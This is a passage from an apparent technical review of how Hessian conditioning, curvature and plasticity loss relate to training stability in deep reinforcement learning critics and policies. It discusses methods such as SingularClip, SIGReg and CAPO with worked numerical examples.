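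On the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, residual gradient learned almost nothing even though its loss was much smaller than DQN's. A large κ is probably not the only reason. When residual gradient raises Q after an unexpected reward, it lowers Q′ by γ times as much, so the average value hardly changes. Wang and Ueda expect this problem to remain even with an optimizer that corrects for curvature.

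In a stochastic environment, an unbiased gradient estimate of the squared Bellman error also needs two independent next states sampled from the same state and action, and a replay buffer usually has only one. Gradient-TD methods avoid the need for a second sample by training a second network to estimate the expected TD error.

Methods that differentiate through the target no longer have to learn slowly. Vincent and colleagues train a sequence of critics, each of which learns to match the previous critic's targets and to make its own targets easier for the next critic to fit. Their method was competitive with semi-gradient algorithms in sample efficiency on 10 Atari games and 6 MuJoCo tasks. They present it as the first gradient-TD method to be competitive on Atari.

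### Does temporal-difference learning counter ill-conditioning?

Schnell, Guastoni and Thuerey (2025), in *Temporal Difference Learning*, argue that the asymmetry of M makes TD learning fast. They write the update matrix as A + rB, where A is symmetric and positive definite, B is antisymmetric, and r sets the amount of rotation. In two dimensions, the valley ½(100x² + y²) with rotation added has the matrix

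[ 100 , r ; −r , 1 ].

| r | Eigenvalues | Learning-rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 1 | 0.020 |
| 40 | 79.7, 21.3 | 0.025 |
| 49.5 | 50.5, 50.5 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 50.5 ± 86.9i | 0.010 |

Moderate rotation raises the smallest eigenvalue from 1 to 50.5, which removes the slow direction. Too much rotation gives the eigenvalues large imaginary parts and lowers the learning-rate limit. Schnell and colleagues prove that in any number of dimensions, the real parts of the eigenvalues stay between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of A. They also give a lower bound on how fast the smallest real part initially rises, which can be very large when A is badly conditioned.

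The chain is an extreme case. The symmetric part of its update Jacobian is a quarter of Wang and Ueda's matrix, so with 100 states the symmetric part has a condition number of 4,130 and a smallest eigenvalue of 0.0005. The full Jacobian, which includes the antisymmetric part, has eigenvalues that are all 1.

But eigenvalues describe only the long-run rate, as does the theory of Schnell and colleagues. In the 100-state chain with η = 0.1, the reward moves back by a tenth of a state per update on average, so it takes about 1,000 updates to reach the first state, whereas at the long-run rate 44 updates should cut the error a hundredfold. The delay doesn't appear in the eigenvalues of either H or M.

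The theory also assumes a linear critic, or a nonlinear one close to its solution, and it requires A to be positive definite. Convergence does not generally guarantee positive definiteness, although Schnell and colleagues treat it as if it does. For example, the rescaled critic in the earlier table converges, with both eigenvalues of M equal to 1, but M has a −1 on its diagonal, so its symmetric part cannot be positive definite.

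Comparing A with A + rB also does not directly compare residual gradient with TD learning, because A is generally not the Hessian of the squared Bellman error. In the 100-state chain, κ is 4,130 for A and 16,400 for that Hessian. The theorem therefore shows that rotation can help, but not how much faster TD learning is than residual gradient on a given task.

Schnell and colleagues combine the two methods by taking the sign of each parameter's step from residual gradient and the size from TD learning. They prove convergence in two dimensions. On a version of the seven-state counterexample, where the Bellman-error Hessian had a κ of about 13,000, plain TD learning diverged, residual gradient stalled at a loss of about 10⁻⁶, and the combined method reached about 10⁻¹⁰. On a 10 × 10 grid with 100 parameters, the combined method was not clearly faster than residual gradient, and they didn't test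 it with neural networks.

### What a well-conditioned Hessian guarantees

If all the Hessian's eigenvalues are positive and κ is close to 1, gradient descent fits a given set of targets quickly. For a linear critic with κ exactly 1, H is a multiple c of the identity, so M = c(I − F). If full refits converge, every eigenvalue of F is smaller than 1 in absolute value, so every eigenvalue of M has a positive real part and plain TD learning also converges at a low enough learning rate.

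No value of κ guarantees that full refits converge. Rescaling or mixing a linear critic's weights can make κ as large or small as one likes without changing the eigenvalues of F, which depend only on the data, the discount and the set of values the critic can represent. Changes in architecture that affect only κ therefore can't make diverging refits converge, but changes such as normalization can if they also alter how the critic generalizes from one state to the next.

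This limits what we can infer from the spectra of the twelve critics on dog-trot. Palenicek and colleagues measured only the fixed-target Hessian, so a critic with batch normalization might be stable because of a lower κ, a smaller F, or both. Measuring M on the same batches would help separate these explanations. The product of M with a vector v is Hv minus the average of γ∇Q(∇Q′·v), which takes little more compute than Hv alone. The Arnoldi algorithm, a relative of Lanczos for asymmetric matrices, can then estimate the outer eigenvalues. For critics trained with Adam, the relevant matrix would be P⁻¹M, with the same preconditioner P as before. An eigenvalue with a clearly negative real part would be a warning sign of divergence that might not appear in the fixed-target spectrum.

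## When curvature disappears

A critic can also train badly because its Hessian has too few large eigenvalues. The loss is then nearly flat along most directions, and gradient descent barely moves the weights along them. Researchers have studied this failure mainly as an explanation for loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to fit new targets during training. Critics are at risk of losing plasticity because every update of the target network gives them new targets.

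*Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) measures plasticity by pausing training and training a copy of the network on random new targets for 2,000 steps with its usual optimizer. Plasticity is the loss of a trivial predictor minus the copy's final loss, averaged over several sets of targets. A network has lost plasticity if copies of its later checkpoints end with higher losses than copies of its early ones.

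### Counting usable directions

The effective rank is one of two common ways to count the directions that still have curvature. It is the smallest number of singular values that together make up more than 99% of the sum of all singular values. For a Hessian, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure.

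Prakash and colleagues use the ε-rank, the number of eigenvalues above a cut-off ε, and derive the cut-off from the training budget. Over K steps, gradient descent multiplies the error along a direction with curvature λ by (1 − ηλ)ᴷ. For this factor to be at most c, λ must be at least

ε = (1 − c^(1/K))/η ≈ −ln(c)/(ηK).

With η = 0.01, 1,000 steps and c = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.23. The table applies both measures to spectra of five eigenvalues.

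| Spectrum | Eigenvalues | Sharpness | κ | Effective rank | ε-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10, 5, 2, 1, 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Collapsed | 4, 0.01, 0.01, 0.001, 0.001 | 4 | 4,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniformly shrunk | 0.01, 0.005, 0.002, 0.001, 0.0005 | 0.01 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| One large outlier | 1000, 5, 2, 1, 0.5 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 5, but training diverges |

Collapse lowers the sharpness from 10 to 4 but raises κ from 20 to 4,000. This makes the loss harder to minimize, although someone tracking only the sharpness would conclude the opposite. After the collapse, 1,000 steps remove only 1% of the error along the flattest directions, and less than 40% even at the stability limit of η = 0.5.

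The uniformly shrunk spectrum is a milder problem because a learning rate a thousand times higher would compensate for it, and Adam would do much of this by itself. In the outlier spectrum, effective rank drops to 1 although no direction has lost curvature, so a falling effective rank can mean either that the bulk has vanished or that an outlier has grown.

Prakash and colleagues also calculate how much error remains in the slow directions, those below the cut-off. Their calculation assumes squared error and a linearized network, whose outputs depend linearly on its trainable weights. If the initial errors have a component of length 5 in the slow directions and c is 0.1, a component of length at least 0.5 remains after K steps, however well the network fits everything else.

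### Growing outliers in a Q-learning network

Lyle and colleagues examined the Hessian of a network trained by Q-learning on a simple task, in which the agent sees a handwritten digit and earns a reward for choosing the matching action. For comparison, a second network started from the same weights and took random steps of the same length. They computed each Hessian from the squared error between the network's outputs and those same outputs plus random noise. This gave both networks errors of about the same size, which removes one confounder that arises when critics are compared on their own temporal-difference errors.

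The largest absolute eigenvalue rose in both networks, but the outliers grew much faster under gradient descent. The gradients for different inputs also began to conflict, so a step that helped with one input hurt with another. This is bad conditioning of the kind seen in the LN critics on dog-trot, with too much curvature in a few directions. In a related experiment, later checkpoints reduced their loss on new targets more slowly rather than simply getting stuck at a high loss, as one would expect if conditioning were the problem.

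Other explanations were inconsistent across tasks. Across 128 DQN agents, weight size, weight rank, feature rank and the share of inactive units were each associated with higher plasticity on some tasks and lower plasticity on others. Lyle and colleagues did not test the Hessian in the same way.

Their Atari results are harder to interpret. Layer normalization improved double DQN across 57 games. According to the main text, the original network had an ill-conditioned Hessian or nearly parallel gradients in many of the games with large gains. However, the appendix reports no obvious correlation between the Hessian's spectrum and the agent's performance. A moderate correlation would have been easy to miss with one seed per game and no summary statistic. Still, this is the broadest look at critic spectra on Atari, and it doesn't support the conditioning account.

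Instability can also flatten the loss. When Lyle and colleagues kept re-randomizing the labels of a digit classifier, Adam with default settings diverged and left most of the ReLU units inactive on every input. Making Adam's average of squared gradients adapt faster and increasing the constant in its denominator prevented the divergence. The loss has no slope or curvature along the weights of a dead unit. In the middle of a critic with 512 units per layer, each dead unit therefore flattens 1,025 directions (512 incoming weights, 512 outgoing weights and a bias). A critic's Hessian could have large outliers early in training that cause a spike in the loss, and that spike could then kill units and collapse the spectrum.

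### Falling rank at the start of new tasks

Lewandowski and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks lose plasticity because they lose directions of curvature. They trained image classifiers on long sequences of tasks, such as classifying the same digits with newly shuffled labels, and first looked for counterexamples to rival explanations. The optimizer's updates grew in a leaky ReLU network even as it lost plasticity. In a tanh network, feature rank fell on an easy version of the task without any loss of plasticity. Forcing the feature rank to stay high did not prevent the leaky ReLU network from losing plasticity.

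The effective rank of the Hessian at the start of each task tracked plasticity better. The two fell together on all four benchmarks, and regularizers that preserved plasticity also preserved the rank. Lewandowski and colleagues measured the rank on the loss without the regularizer. This is the right choice because weight decay adds curvature that only pulls the weights towards zero and doesn't help the network fit new labels. Even with batch normalization, a ResNet-18 lost both rank and plasticity on CIFAR-10 unless they regularized it.

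These ranks are estimates from the gradients of individual examples. In a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, the estimate was accurate for the first few tasks and less accurate later, though it still followed the trend. Effective rank also drops when an outlier eigenvalue grows, so the results fit both a vanishing bulk and the growing outliers that Lyle and colleagues found.

Prakash and colleagues settled part of this question in 2026 by estimating whole spectra with the Lanczos algorithm. In one of their benchmarks, Continual ImageNet, each task is to distinguish a new pair of image classes. At the start of task 50, the Hessian of an ordinary network had a broad bulk of positive eigenvalues. By task 300, most of the bulk had shrunk to near zero and only a few isolated eigenvalues remained. This change, which Prakash and colleagues call spectral collapse, came before the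 network failed to learn.

Accuracy rose with the ε-rank at the start of a task on Continual ImageNet and on Permuted MNIST, where each task scrambles the pixels of the digits differently. The pattern was unclear on Incremental CIFAR, where each task adds five classes to those the network has already trained on. By the last task, the network has trained on 95 of the 100 classes, and a network that has fitted most of its data tends to have a low-rank Hessian anyway. A low ε-rank can therefore mean there is little new to learn. The same ambiguity would affect a critic, whose targets usually change only a little at each update.

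The theory behind the collapse also has a gap for cross-entropy. In the linearized network, training cannot change the gradients of the outputs, and the ε-rank of the matrix built from those gradients stayed roughly flat. The ε-rank fell only when this matrix was weighted by the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, diag(p) − ppᵀ. The predicted probabilities p must therefore have caused the fall, and these second derivatives vanish as the probabilities approach 0 or 1.

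A network that is confident but wrong can still learn quickly. Suppose a two-class classifier with a single logit z starts at z = 6.9, which gives the wrong class a probability of 0.999. The curvature is only 0.001, far below the cut-off of 0.23, so this direction would count as unusable under the ε-rank. But the gradient is almost 1, and 1,000 steps of gradient descent at η = 0.01 cut the loss from 6.9 to about 0.37. Low curvature at the start of a task is still a symptom worth measuring, but with cross-entropy it doesn't show that gradient descent will be slow. An MSE critic can't lose curvature through overconfidence, because the second derivative of its loss with respect to its output is always 1. Its Gauss-Newton term can collapse only if the gradients of Q shrink or become alike.

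### Keeping the rank high

Prakash and colleagues designed a regularizer, L2-ER, to prevent the collapse. It adds weight decay to the loss and rewards a high effective rank of each layer's features. They define effective rank here as the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, scaled to sum to 1. Gradient descent can increase this quantity smoothly.

Targeting features makes sense because a single layer's Gauss-Newton matrix is roughly the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, the second moments of the layer's inputs and the second moments of the gradients that reach its outputs. The rank of a Kronecker product is the product of the two ranks, so higher-rank features produce curvature in more directions. Condition numbers also multiply. If they are 100 for the inputs and 50 for the gradients, the layer's block has a κ of 5,000, and perfectly conditioned features would still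 leave a κ of 50.

L2-ER preserved plasticity on all three image benchmarks and on Slippery Ant, a reinforcement learning task in which a simulated four-legged robot must keep adapting to changes in friction. On Slippery Ant, networks lost plasticity under ordinary training and with the rank reward alone. Weight decay alone prevented the loss, as did three other methods: resetting little-used units, combining layer normalization with weight decay, and limiting the largest singular value of each weight matrix.

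These returns are consistent with the collapse account but give little reason to prefer it to other explanations. If low feature rank had been the main cause of the robot's decline, the rank reward should have helped by itself. Weight decay also keeps the weights small, which has benefits unrelated to rank, such as preventing the effective learning rate from falling in normalized layers. The comparisons of ε-rank with performance cover only the image tasks. Prakash and colleagues describe their claim that collapse causes loss of plasticity as empirical, and they leave the theory for reinforcement learning to future work.

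### Flat losses in deep Atari networks

The most direct evidence from reinforcement learning comes from Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PQN, which has no replay buffer or target network, on Atari games and varied the depth and width of its fully connected layers. Only shallow networks reached high returns. As depth increased, more units became inactive, the rank of the features fell and the gradients shrank.

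The trace of the Hessian of the temporal-difference loss was high in the shallow networks that learned and near zero in the deep networks that failed. Creus Castanyer and colleagues use the trace as a proxy for sharpness and interpret the near-zero values as poor conditioning. But the trace is a poor guide to conditioning, because it also approaches zero when all the eigenvalues shrink by the same factor, which leaves the condition number κ unchanged.

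What the trace does measure is easy to work out for a ReLU critic with squared error ½(Q − y)² and no normalization. With all other weights fixed, Q is piecewise linear in any single weight, so its second derivative with respect to that weight is zero. The residual term then adds nothing to the diagonal of the Hessian, and

trace(H) = average of ‖∇Q‖².

In the two-weight critic from earlier, with both weights at 1, the eigenvalues add up to 2 regardless of the error. PQN's layer normalization adds other terms to the trace, but the average squared gradient is still part of it. The vanishing trace and vanishing gradients in the deep networks therefore largely show the same thing, that the critic's predictions hardly change when its weights change.

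Deep networks learned CIFAR-10 as well as shallow ones when the labels were fixed, so depth alone did not cause the failure. When Creus Castanyer and colleagues shuffled the labels periodically, the deep networks stopped recovering and their gradients shrank. Adding connections from the image encoder to every later layer restored both the gradients and the returns of deep PQN agents, as did changing the optimizer.

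It is less clear that low curvature stopped the agents from learning. PQN trains with a variant of Adam, which would compensate for gradients that had all shrunk by the same factor. But Adam cannot revive dead units or restore distinctions between states that the features have lost. Low returns could also have caused some of the flatness, because an agent that rarely scores gives its network little reward signal to learn from. The results average over only three seeds.

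Even so, these results count against the idea that a smaller largest eigenvalue is better. On dog-trot, the designs with smaller largest eigenvalues tended to earn higher returns, but on Atari, the networks with the least total curvature earned the lowest. Prakash and colleagues found a small effect in the same direction as the Atari result on Permuted MNIST, where a network with plain weight decay had a narrower range of eigenvalues than the best methods and lost about 1% of accuracy over training. The growing outliers that Lyle and colleagues saw instead support the idea that smaller is better.

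All of these results are compatible with a broad version of the conditioning explanation, in which a network needs enough curvature in many directions and not too much in any one. Most of the support for this version comes from image classifiers. More results would also fit it than the original claim, because both high and low sharpness can count as bad conditioning. Testing it requires a measure fixed in advance, such as the share of the error that lies in directions where the optimizer can reduce it within its budget.

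### Conditioning of weights

Some recent work on plasticity reports condition numbers of weight matrices or features, which can behave differently from the κ of the Hessian. Suppose a layer's inputs have a variance of 10,000 in one direction and 1 in another. A weight matrix that multiplies the first direction by 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged has a condition number of 100, but its outputs have equal variance in both directions. The Hessian of a linear critic that uses these outputs has κ = 1. Replacing the weights with the identity matrix lowers their condition number to 1 but raises the Hessian's κ to 10,000.

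*SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) found that the condition numbers of most layers' weight matrices grow roughly exponentially as a network trains on changing tasks. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each layer's transposed weight matrix, so if the gradient for a new task lies along directions with small singular values, little of it reaches the earlier layers.

To test this, Kastner and colleagues built networks whose weight matrices had d equal large singular values. They made the rest about 100,000 times smaller and kept the overall norm the same for every d. They then trained the networks on a fixed set of digit images. Networks with fewer large singular values needed more steps to classify every training image correctly. Because the researchers set the singular values themselves, this is better causal evidence than a correlation.

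But the condition number of these matrices is about 100,000 for every d below full rank, so it cannot explain the differences in speed. The number of usable directions did vary. The largest singular value also varied, because with the norm held fixed, a single large singular value is ten times as large as each of a hundred would be.

The theorem suggests a modest effect. In a two-layer linear network with fixed weight norms, the time to learn a new task grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the condition number, so raising the condition number from 100 to 10,000 roughly doubles this lower bound. On a quadratic loss, the same change in the Hessian's κ makes the slowest direction converge a hundred times more slowly.

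Kastner and colleagues' remedy, SingularClip, periodically clips every singular value of every weight matrix to between 1/c and c, so that no condition number exceeds c². It beat all six alternatives on five sequences of image tasks. In tests on some of these sequences, capping only the large singular values helped a lot, but less than clipping at both ends. Raising only the small ones did about as well as no intervention, which they attribute to unchecked growth of the weights.

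The reinforcement learning experiments used c = 4 and applied SingularClip to SAC every 200,000 environment steps on the DeepMind Control Suite. With one update per environment step, plain SAC did better than SAC with clipping, and looser clipping gave higher returns. With four or eight updates per step, returns improved much more with clipping than without it. SingularClip also beat periodic network resets at every update ratio. On a hard humanoid task, the agent with resets earned no reward, while the clipped agent outperformed plain SAC.

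Kastner and colleagues also replaced the resets in BRO, a larger agent, with clipping. Returns were higher than with resets until about 800,000 steps and similar afterwards. Clipping thus seems a less disruptive way to restore plasticity than resetting, but well-conditioned weights do not improve returns when a lack of plasticity isn't what limits performance. They tracked the weights' condition numbers, so we cannot tell from their results whether clipping improved the κ of the critic's Hessian.

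### Conditioning of features

Features are more closely linked to the Hessian. For a critic with a linear output layer, Q = wᵀφ, and the loss (Q − y)², the Hessian with respect to w is 2Σ, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data. The output layer's block of the Hessian therefore has the same condition number κ as Σ. If the full Hessian is positive definite, its condition number is at least as large as that of this block, so a badly conditioned Σ guarantees a badly conditioned critic. The critic can still be badly conditioned when Σ is not, because the full Hessian also depends on the other parameters.

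Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, use Σ to analyse how well the output weights follow moving targets. They assume that Σ stays constant and that learning takes very small steps. If e is the gap between the current weights and the best weights w* for the current targets, then

de/dt = −2Σe − dw*/dt.

Along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue λ, the gap settles at v/(2λ), where v is the speed of w* in that direction. Suppose two features have a total variance of 2 and w* moves at speed 1 along each eigenvector. If both eigenvalues are 1, the average squared prediction error settles at 0.5. If they are 1.9 and 0.1, it settles at about 2.6, almost all of it from the flatter direction.

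This is a concrete reason to expect conditioning to matter more for a critic than for a network with fixed targets, which would eventually fit them whether conditioning is good or poor. However, the analysis treats the targets' motion as given, so it leaves out the feedback from the critic's own updates that can make bootstrapped learning diverge.

Saheb Pasand and colleagues add a regularizer called SIGReg to keep Σ close to a multiple of the identity. It projects the features onto random directions and penalizes each projection's distribution for differing from a Gaussian with a fixed variance. With PQN, SIGReg increased the area under the learning curve on 51 of 57 Atari games, with a median gain of 138%. It also kept the rank of the features high and reduced the number of inactive units. PPO, an on-policy algorithm, also improved on most games, but by less.

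The ablations suggest that the κ of the features explains only part of SIGReg's benefit. A regularizer that equalizes the variances without making the features Gaussian helped less than SIGReg. So did versions of SIGReg with Laplace or logistic target distributions, even though these targets also have equal variance in every direction. If all the versions reached their targets, they produced the same κ in the output layer but different returns. Saheb Pasand and colleagues attribute the Gaussian's advantage to its thin tails, which make extreme feature values rare.

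## Curvature of the policy objective

The policy network's objective can also be badly conditioned. This objective is the expected return J(θ) of an agent following a policy π with parameters θ. Training increases J, so the curvature that makes a step overshoot is negative.

### A surrogate for the expected return

With a fixed batch and fixed targets, software can compute a critic's loss exactly at any parameters. An algorithm can only estimate the expected return, by running the policy and averaging the results, and every change to θ calls for new runs. Policy gradient methods therefore use data from the current policy to build a surrogate objective,

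L(θ′) = J(θ) + Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π_θ′(a|s) A(s, a).

Here d(s) is how often the current policy visits state s, and the advantage A(s, a) is how much better action a is than the policy's average action in that state. The surrogate matches the true objective's value and slope at θ, but becomes unreliable further away because a new policy visits different states.

Suppose a robot earns a return of 1 if it keeps its balance for 100 steps, and it picks a safe action with probability p at each step. The expected return is p¹⁰⁰, which is 0.37 at p = 0.99 but 0.13 at p = 0.98. The surrogate built at 0.99 is a straight line in p and predicts a return of −0.004 at 0.98, which is impossible. PPO (proximal policy optimization) deals with this by clipping, which stops an action from contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved more than a set amount, typically 20%, in the direction its advantage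 favors.

### The Hessian and the Fisher matrix

Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, describe the effect of a policy update with two matrices. The Hessian of the objective is

H = E[Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ) (∇log π ∇log πᵀ + ∇²log π)],

and it predicts that a step Δ changes the objective by m_H = gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ, where g is the policy gradient. The formula holds the state frequencies and advantages fixed, so it is really the Hessian of the surrogate. In the balance example its value is 0 with respect to p, although the true second derivative at 0.99 is about 3,700. The fixed-target Hessian of a critic has a similar gap, since it leaves out the effect of an update on the targets.

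The Fisher information matrix, F = E[∇log π ∇log πᵀ], measures how strongly the parameters affect behavior and contains no rewards. For a small parameter step Δ, m_F = ½ΔᵀFΔ approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies, a standard measure of how much their action probabilities differ.

The Hessian of the return can be zero when the Fisher matrix is not. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with probability ½ each, and a single parameter z sets the difference between their logits. If both actions give a reward of 1, the return is the same for every z, so the Hessian is 0. The Fisher matrix is still ¼, because changing z changes the action probabilities.

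### An early study of policy conditioning

Asadulaev, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2019), in *Conditioning of Reinforcement Learning Agents and its Policy Regularization Application*, studied the policy's input-output Jacobian, which describes how the actions change when the state changes. They measured neither of the matrices discussed above. They added a small disturbance to each state, divided the change in the policy's output by the size of the disturbance, and penalized ratios outside the range 1 to 20.

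This ratio is not a condition number. A Jacobian with singular values 10 and 0.001 has a condition number of 10,000, but a disturbance halfway between its two singular directions gives a ratio of about 7 and incurs no penalty.

Across PPO runs with different hyperparameters, policies with lower rewards tended to have worse ratios, though the pattern was unclear on Ant. The penalty improved TRPO, a predecessor of PPO that limits the KL divergence of each update, on six of eight tasks. PPO's results were mixed, with reward rising from 10 to 941 on HalfCheetah but falling from 107 to 19 on Hopper and from 414 to 295 on Ant.

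### Steep directions in PPO and SAC

Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces*, measured the Hessians of actors and critics. They trained PPO and SAC on 12 control tasks with ten seeds each. For PPO they estimated each Hessian from a million fresh state-action pairs, and for SAC from the whole replay buffer. The PPO spectra they plotted had a few large eigenvalues and a bulk near zero for both the actor and the critic.

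They then calculated how much of the gradient's squared length lay along the 100 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A random set of 100 directions would capture very little:

| Network | Parameters | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| PPO actor or critic | about 5,000 | 2% |
| SAC actor | about 70,000 | 0.14% |
| SAC's two critics together | about 140,000 | 0.07% |

The measured shares were far higher, and higher for critics than for actors. The steep directions also changed slowly: those at 100,000 steps still overlapped considerably with those at 500,000, and the overlap was greater for critics than for actors.

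These results extend the first premise of the conditioning argument to policies, but they don't show that the steep directions cause trouble. Large eigenvalues normally produce a gradient concentrated in the steep directions. In the valley ½(100x² + y²), at x = y = 1, the steep x direction accounts for 99.99% of the gradient's squared length.

Schneider and colleagues also trained 100 agents per algorithm and task with random hyperparameters. The best returns varied widely, but the critic's gradient was highly concentrated in every configuration, so this concentration can't explain why some agents performed better than others.

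In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) moved policies along accurately estimated gradients. In almost every environment, they found "cliffs", where the return held steady or rose briefly and then dropped sharply. Schneider and colleagues suggest that cliffs appear along the gradient because the gradient tends to lie in directions of high curvature.

To test whether cliffs affect training, Sullivan and colleagues briefly trained agents from 12 checkpoints near cliffs and 12 away from them. With A2C, an older policy gradient method without clipping, return fell by 0.3% to 8.5% near cliffs in all eight hyperparameter settings, but rose in seven of the eight elsewhere. PPO's return never changed by more than 0.4%, so it avoided the cliffs but also learned almost nothing in these short runs.

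### Curvature and exploration

Many policies for continuous control draw actions from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. The Fisher information about the mean action is 1/σ², so as the policy becomes less random, the same change in its mean alters its behavior more.

*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* reports that the sharpness of PPO's surrogate follows roughly the same 1/σ² rule. In the experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to reach targets while σ was reset to its starting value every 500 iterations. The resets changed σ much faster than anything else changed, so they give better evidence that σ affects sharpness than a correlation over ordinary training would.

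On Slippery Ant, where PPO normally collapses, the researchers let σ shrink as usual but multiplied the learning rate by σ² to compensate for the sharpness. This prevented the collapse, but rewards stalled slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for other methods. When they instead gave standard PPO the values of σ from a run with weight decay and a retuned Adam, it did about as well as that run. Sharpness could thus explain the collapse, but a stable optimizer wasn't enough for high returns when the policy explored too little.

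### Curvature-Aware Policy Optimization

Melo and colleagues apply the two matrices to language models that learn to solve mathematics problems. Their baseline is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has no critic. It samples a group of answers to each question, eight in their experiments, and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

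*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, 2026) interprets this division in terms of curvature. If the reward is 0 or 1 and a single logit sets the success probability p, the reward's variance is p(1 − p), and the magnitude of the expected reward's curvature is at most this variance. The objective is therefore nearly flat for questions with little reward variance, and dividing by their small standard deviation lengthens the steps, much as an adaptive optimizer would. But in Ge's experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, different ways of normalizing performed about equally well.

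Melo and colleagues' own method, Curvature-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), removes individual tokens from the GRPO update if it predicts that they would change the policy or the objective too much:

1. CAPO models only the output layer, a matrix that turns the last hidden features into a logit for each possible token. The full Hessian and Fisher matrix would be far too large.
2. For each token in an answer, it estimates the Adam step that the token's gradient would cause in this layer, and the resulting change v in the logits.
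3. It predicts the effects of that step. Let p be the vector of token probabilities and u the vector with 1 for the sampled token and 0 elsewhere, minus p. Then m_F = ½(u·v)² and m_H = A[u·v + ½(u·v)² − ½vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)v].
4. It masks the token if m_F exceeds 0.0001 or m_H lies outside ±0.01, and updates the whole model using the remaining tokens.

For a single token, the expression in square brackets is, to second order, the relative change in that token's probability. The Fisher limit caps this change at about 1.4%, so CAPO works much like very tight clipping applied before the step.

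Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and a step raises the sampled token's logit by 0.01 and lowers the other's by 0.01. If the sampled token has probability 0.9, m_F is 0.000002 and CAPO keeps the token. If it has probability 0.1, m_F is 0.00016 and CAPO masks it. In both cases the second-order terms make up less than 1% of m_H, so the Hessian hardly affects the decision. Masking the same number of tokens based only on low probability would be a useful control, but the paper's ablations don't include one.

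Melo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, CAPO never lowers the expected return, but the theorem doesn't cover the version they ran. The theorem requires every accepted update to have a predicted improvement above a positive threshold, whereas the ±0.01 rule accepts updates with small predicted losses and rejects those with large predicted gains.

### The thirtyfold gain over GRPO

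The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with five seeds, under two regimes:

| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000003 | 0.000015 |
| Batch size | 1,152 | 96 |
| GRPO | stable | collapses |
| CAPO | not reported | stable |

CAPO in the aggressive regime needed 30 times fewer generated answers than conservative GRPO on MATH, and 9 times fewer on a set of eight benchmarks. It masked at most about 8% of tokens early in training and under 2% later.

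The thirtyfold figure reflects different settings as well as different algorithms. If both methods needed the same number of updates, the smaller batch alone would give a factor of 12. The aggressive settings also made GRPO learn faster at first, before its accuracy fell well below that of the untrained model. CAPO made these settings usable. Standard PPO clipping failed to do so with several updates per batch, and tighter clipping reduced accuracy. A strong penalty on the KL divergence from the original model prevented collapse but also reduced accuracy.

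GRPO has no critic, so these collapses can't come from a badly conditioned one. They add to the evidence that overly large steps destabilize reinforcement learning, but give little evidence that a bad spectrum is the reason. Melo and colleagues did not measure the largest eigenvalue or the condition number κ, and m_F grows with the square of the step even if the Fisher matrix stays the same.

### Noise in the policy gradient

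Policy gradients are also very noisy. On HalfCheetah, Sullivan and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the return was on average 109% of its mean. Detecting a 2% change in return would take thousands of episodes, since even 3,000 give a standard error of about 2%. They also cite a 2020 finding by Ilyas and colleagues that policy gradients estimated from few samples rarely improved the policy more than a random direction did.

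If the noise has covariance Σ, a step of plain gradient ascent changes the objective on average by about

η‖g‖² + ½η²[gᵀHg + trace(HΣ)].

The last term multiplies curvature by noise, so either one can make a helpful step harmful. For a single parameter with gradient 1, curvature −10, learning rate 0.05 and a noise variance of 10, a step lowers the objective by 0.0875 on average. Changing the curvature to −2 would make the average step raise the objective by 0.0225. Keeping the curvature at −10 and using a batch 12 times larger would raise it by 0.027.

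Noise also distorts measurements of the curvature. Suppose an agent takes one action a, earns −a², and has a Gaussian policy with mean 1 and standard deviation σ = 0.1. The curvature of the expected return with respect to the mean is −2 for any σ. An estimate from one action, even with the exact advantage, has a standard deviation of about 64, and averaging 1,000 actions still leaves a standard error of 2. The 1/σ² theorem in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* is about the average sharpness of these single-sample Hessians. That average can grow even when the true objective does not become sharper. The robot-arm measurements used batches of about 25,000 samples, so noise affects them less.

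*Edge of Stochastic Stability* finds that gradient noise from small batches can lower the true sharpness in supervised learning. A policy's low sharpness may therefore result from noisy gradients rather than an easy objective.

The aggressive regime in the CAPO experiments used a learning rate five times higher and a smaller batch, which made the noise about 3.5 times larger relative to the gradient. Melo and colleagues changed both settings together, so it is unclear whether the collapse depends on the noise. Running GRPO with the higher learning rate and the full batch would test this.

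## Does better conditioning cause better returns?

On dog-trot, critics with lower condition numbers tended to earn higher returns. According to the conditioning argument, poor minimization of the critic loss lowers returns, and designs such as batch normalization (BN) raise returns because they improve the spectrum. These causal claims go beyond the correlation, and testing them requires experiments that change the conditioning without changing other influences on the return.

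### What a causal test requires

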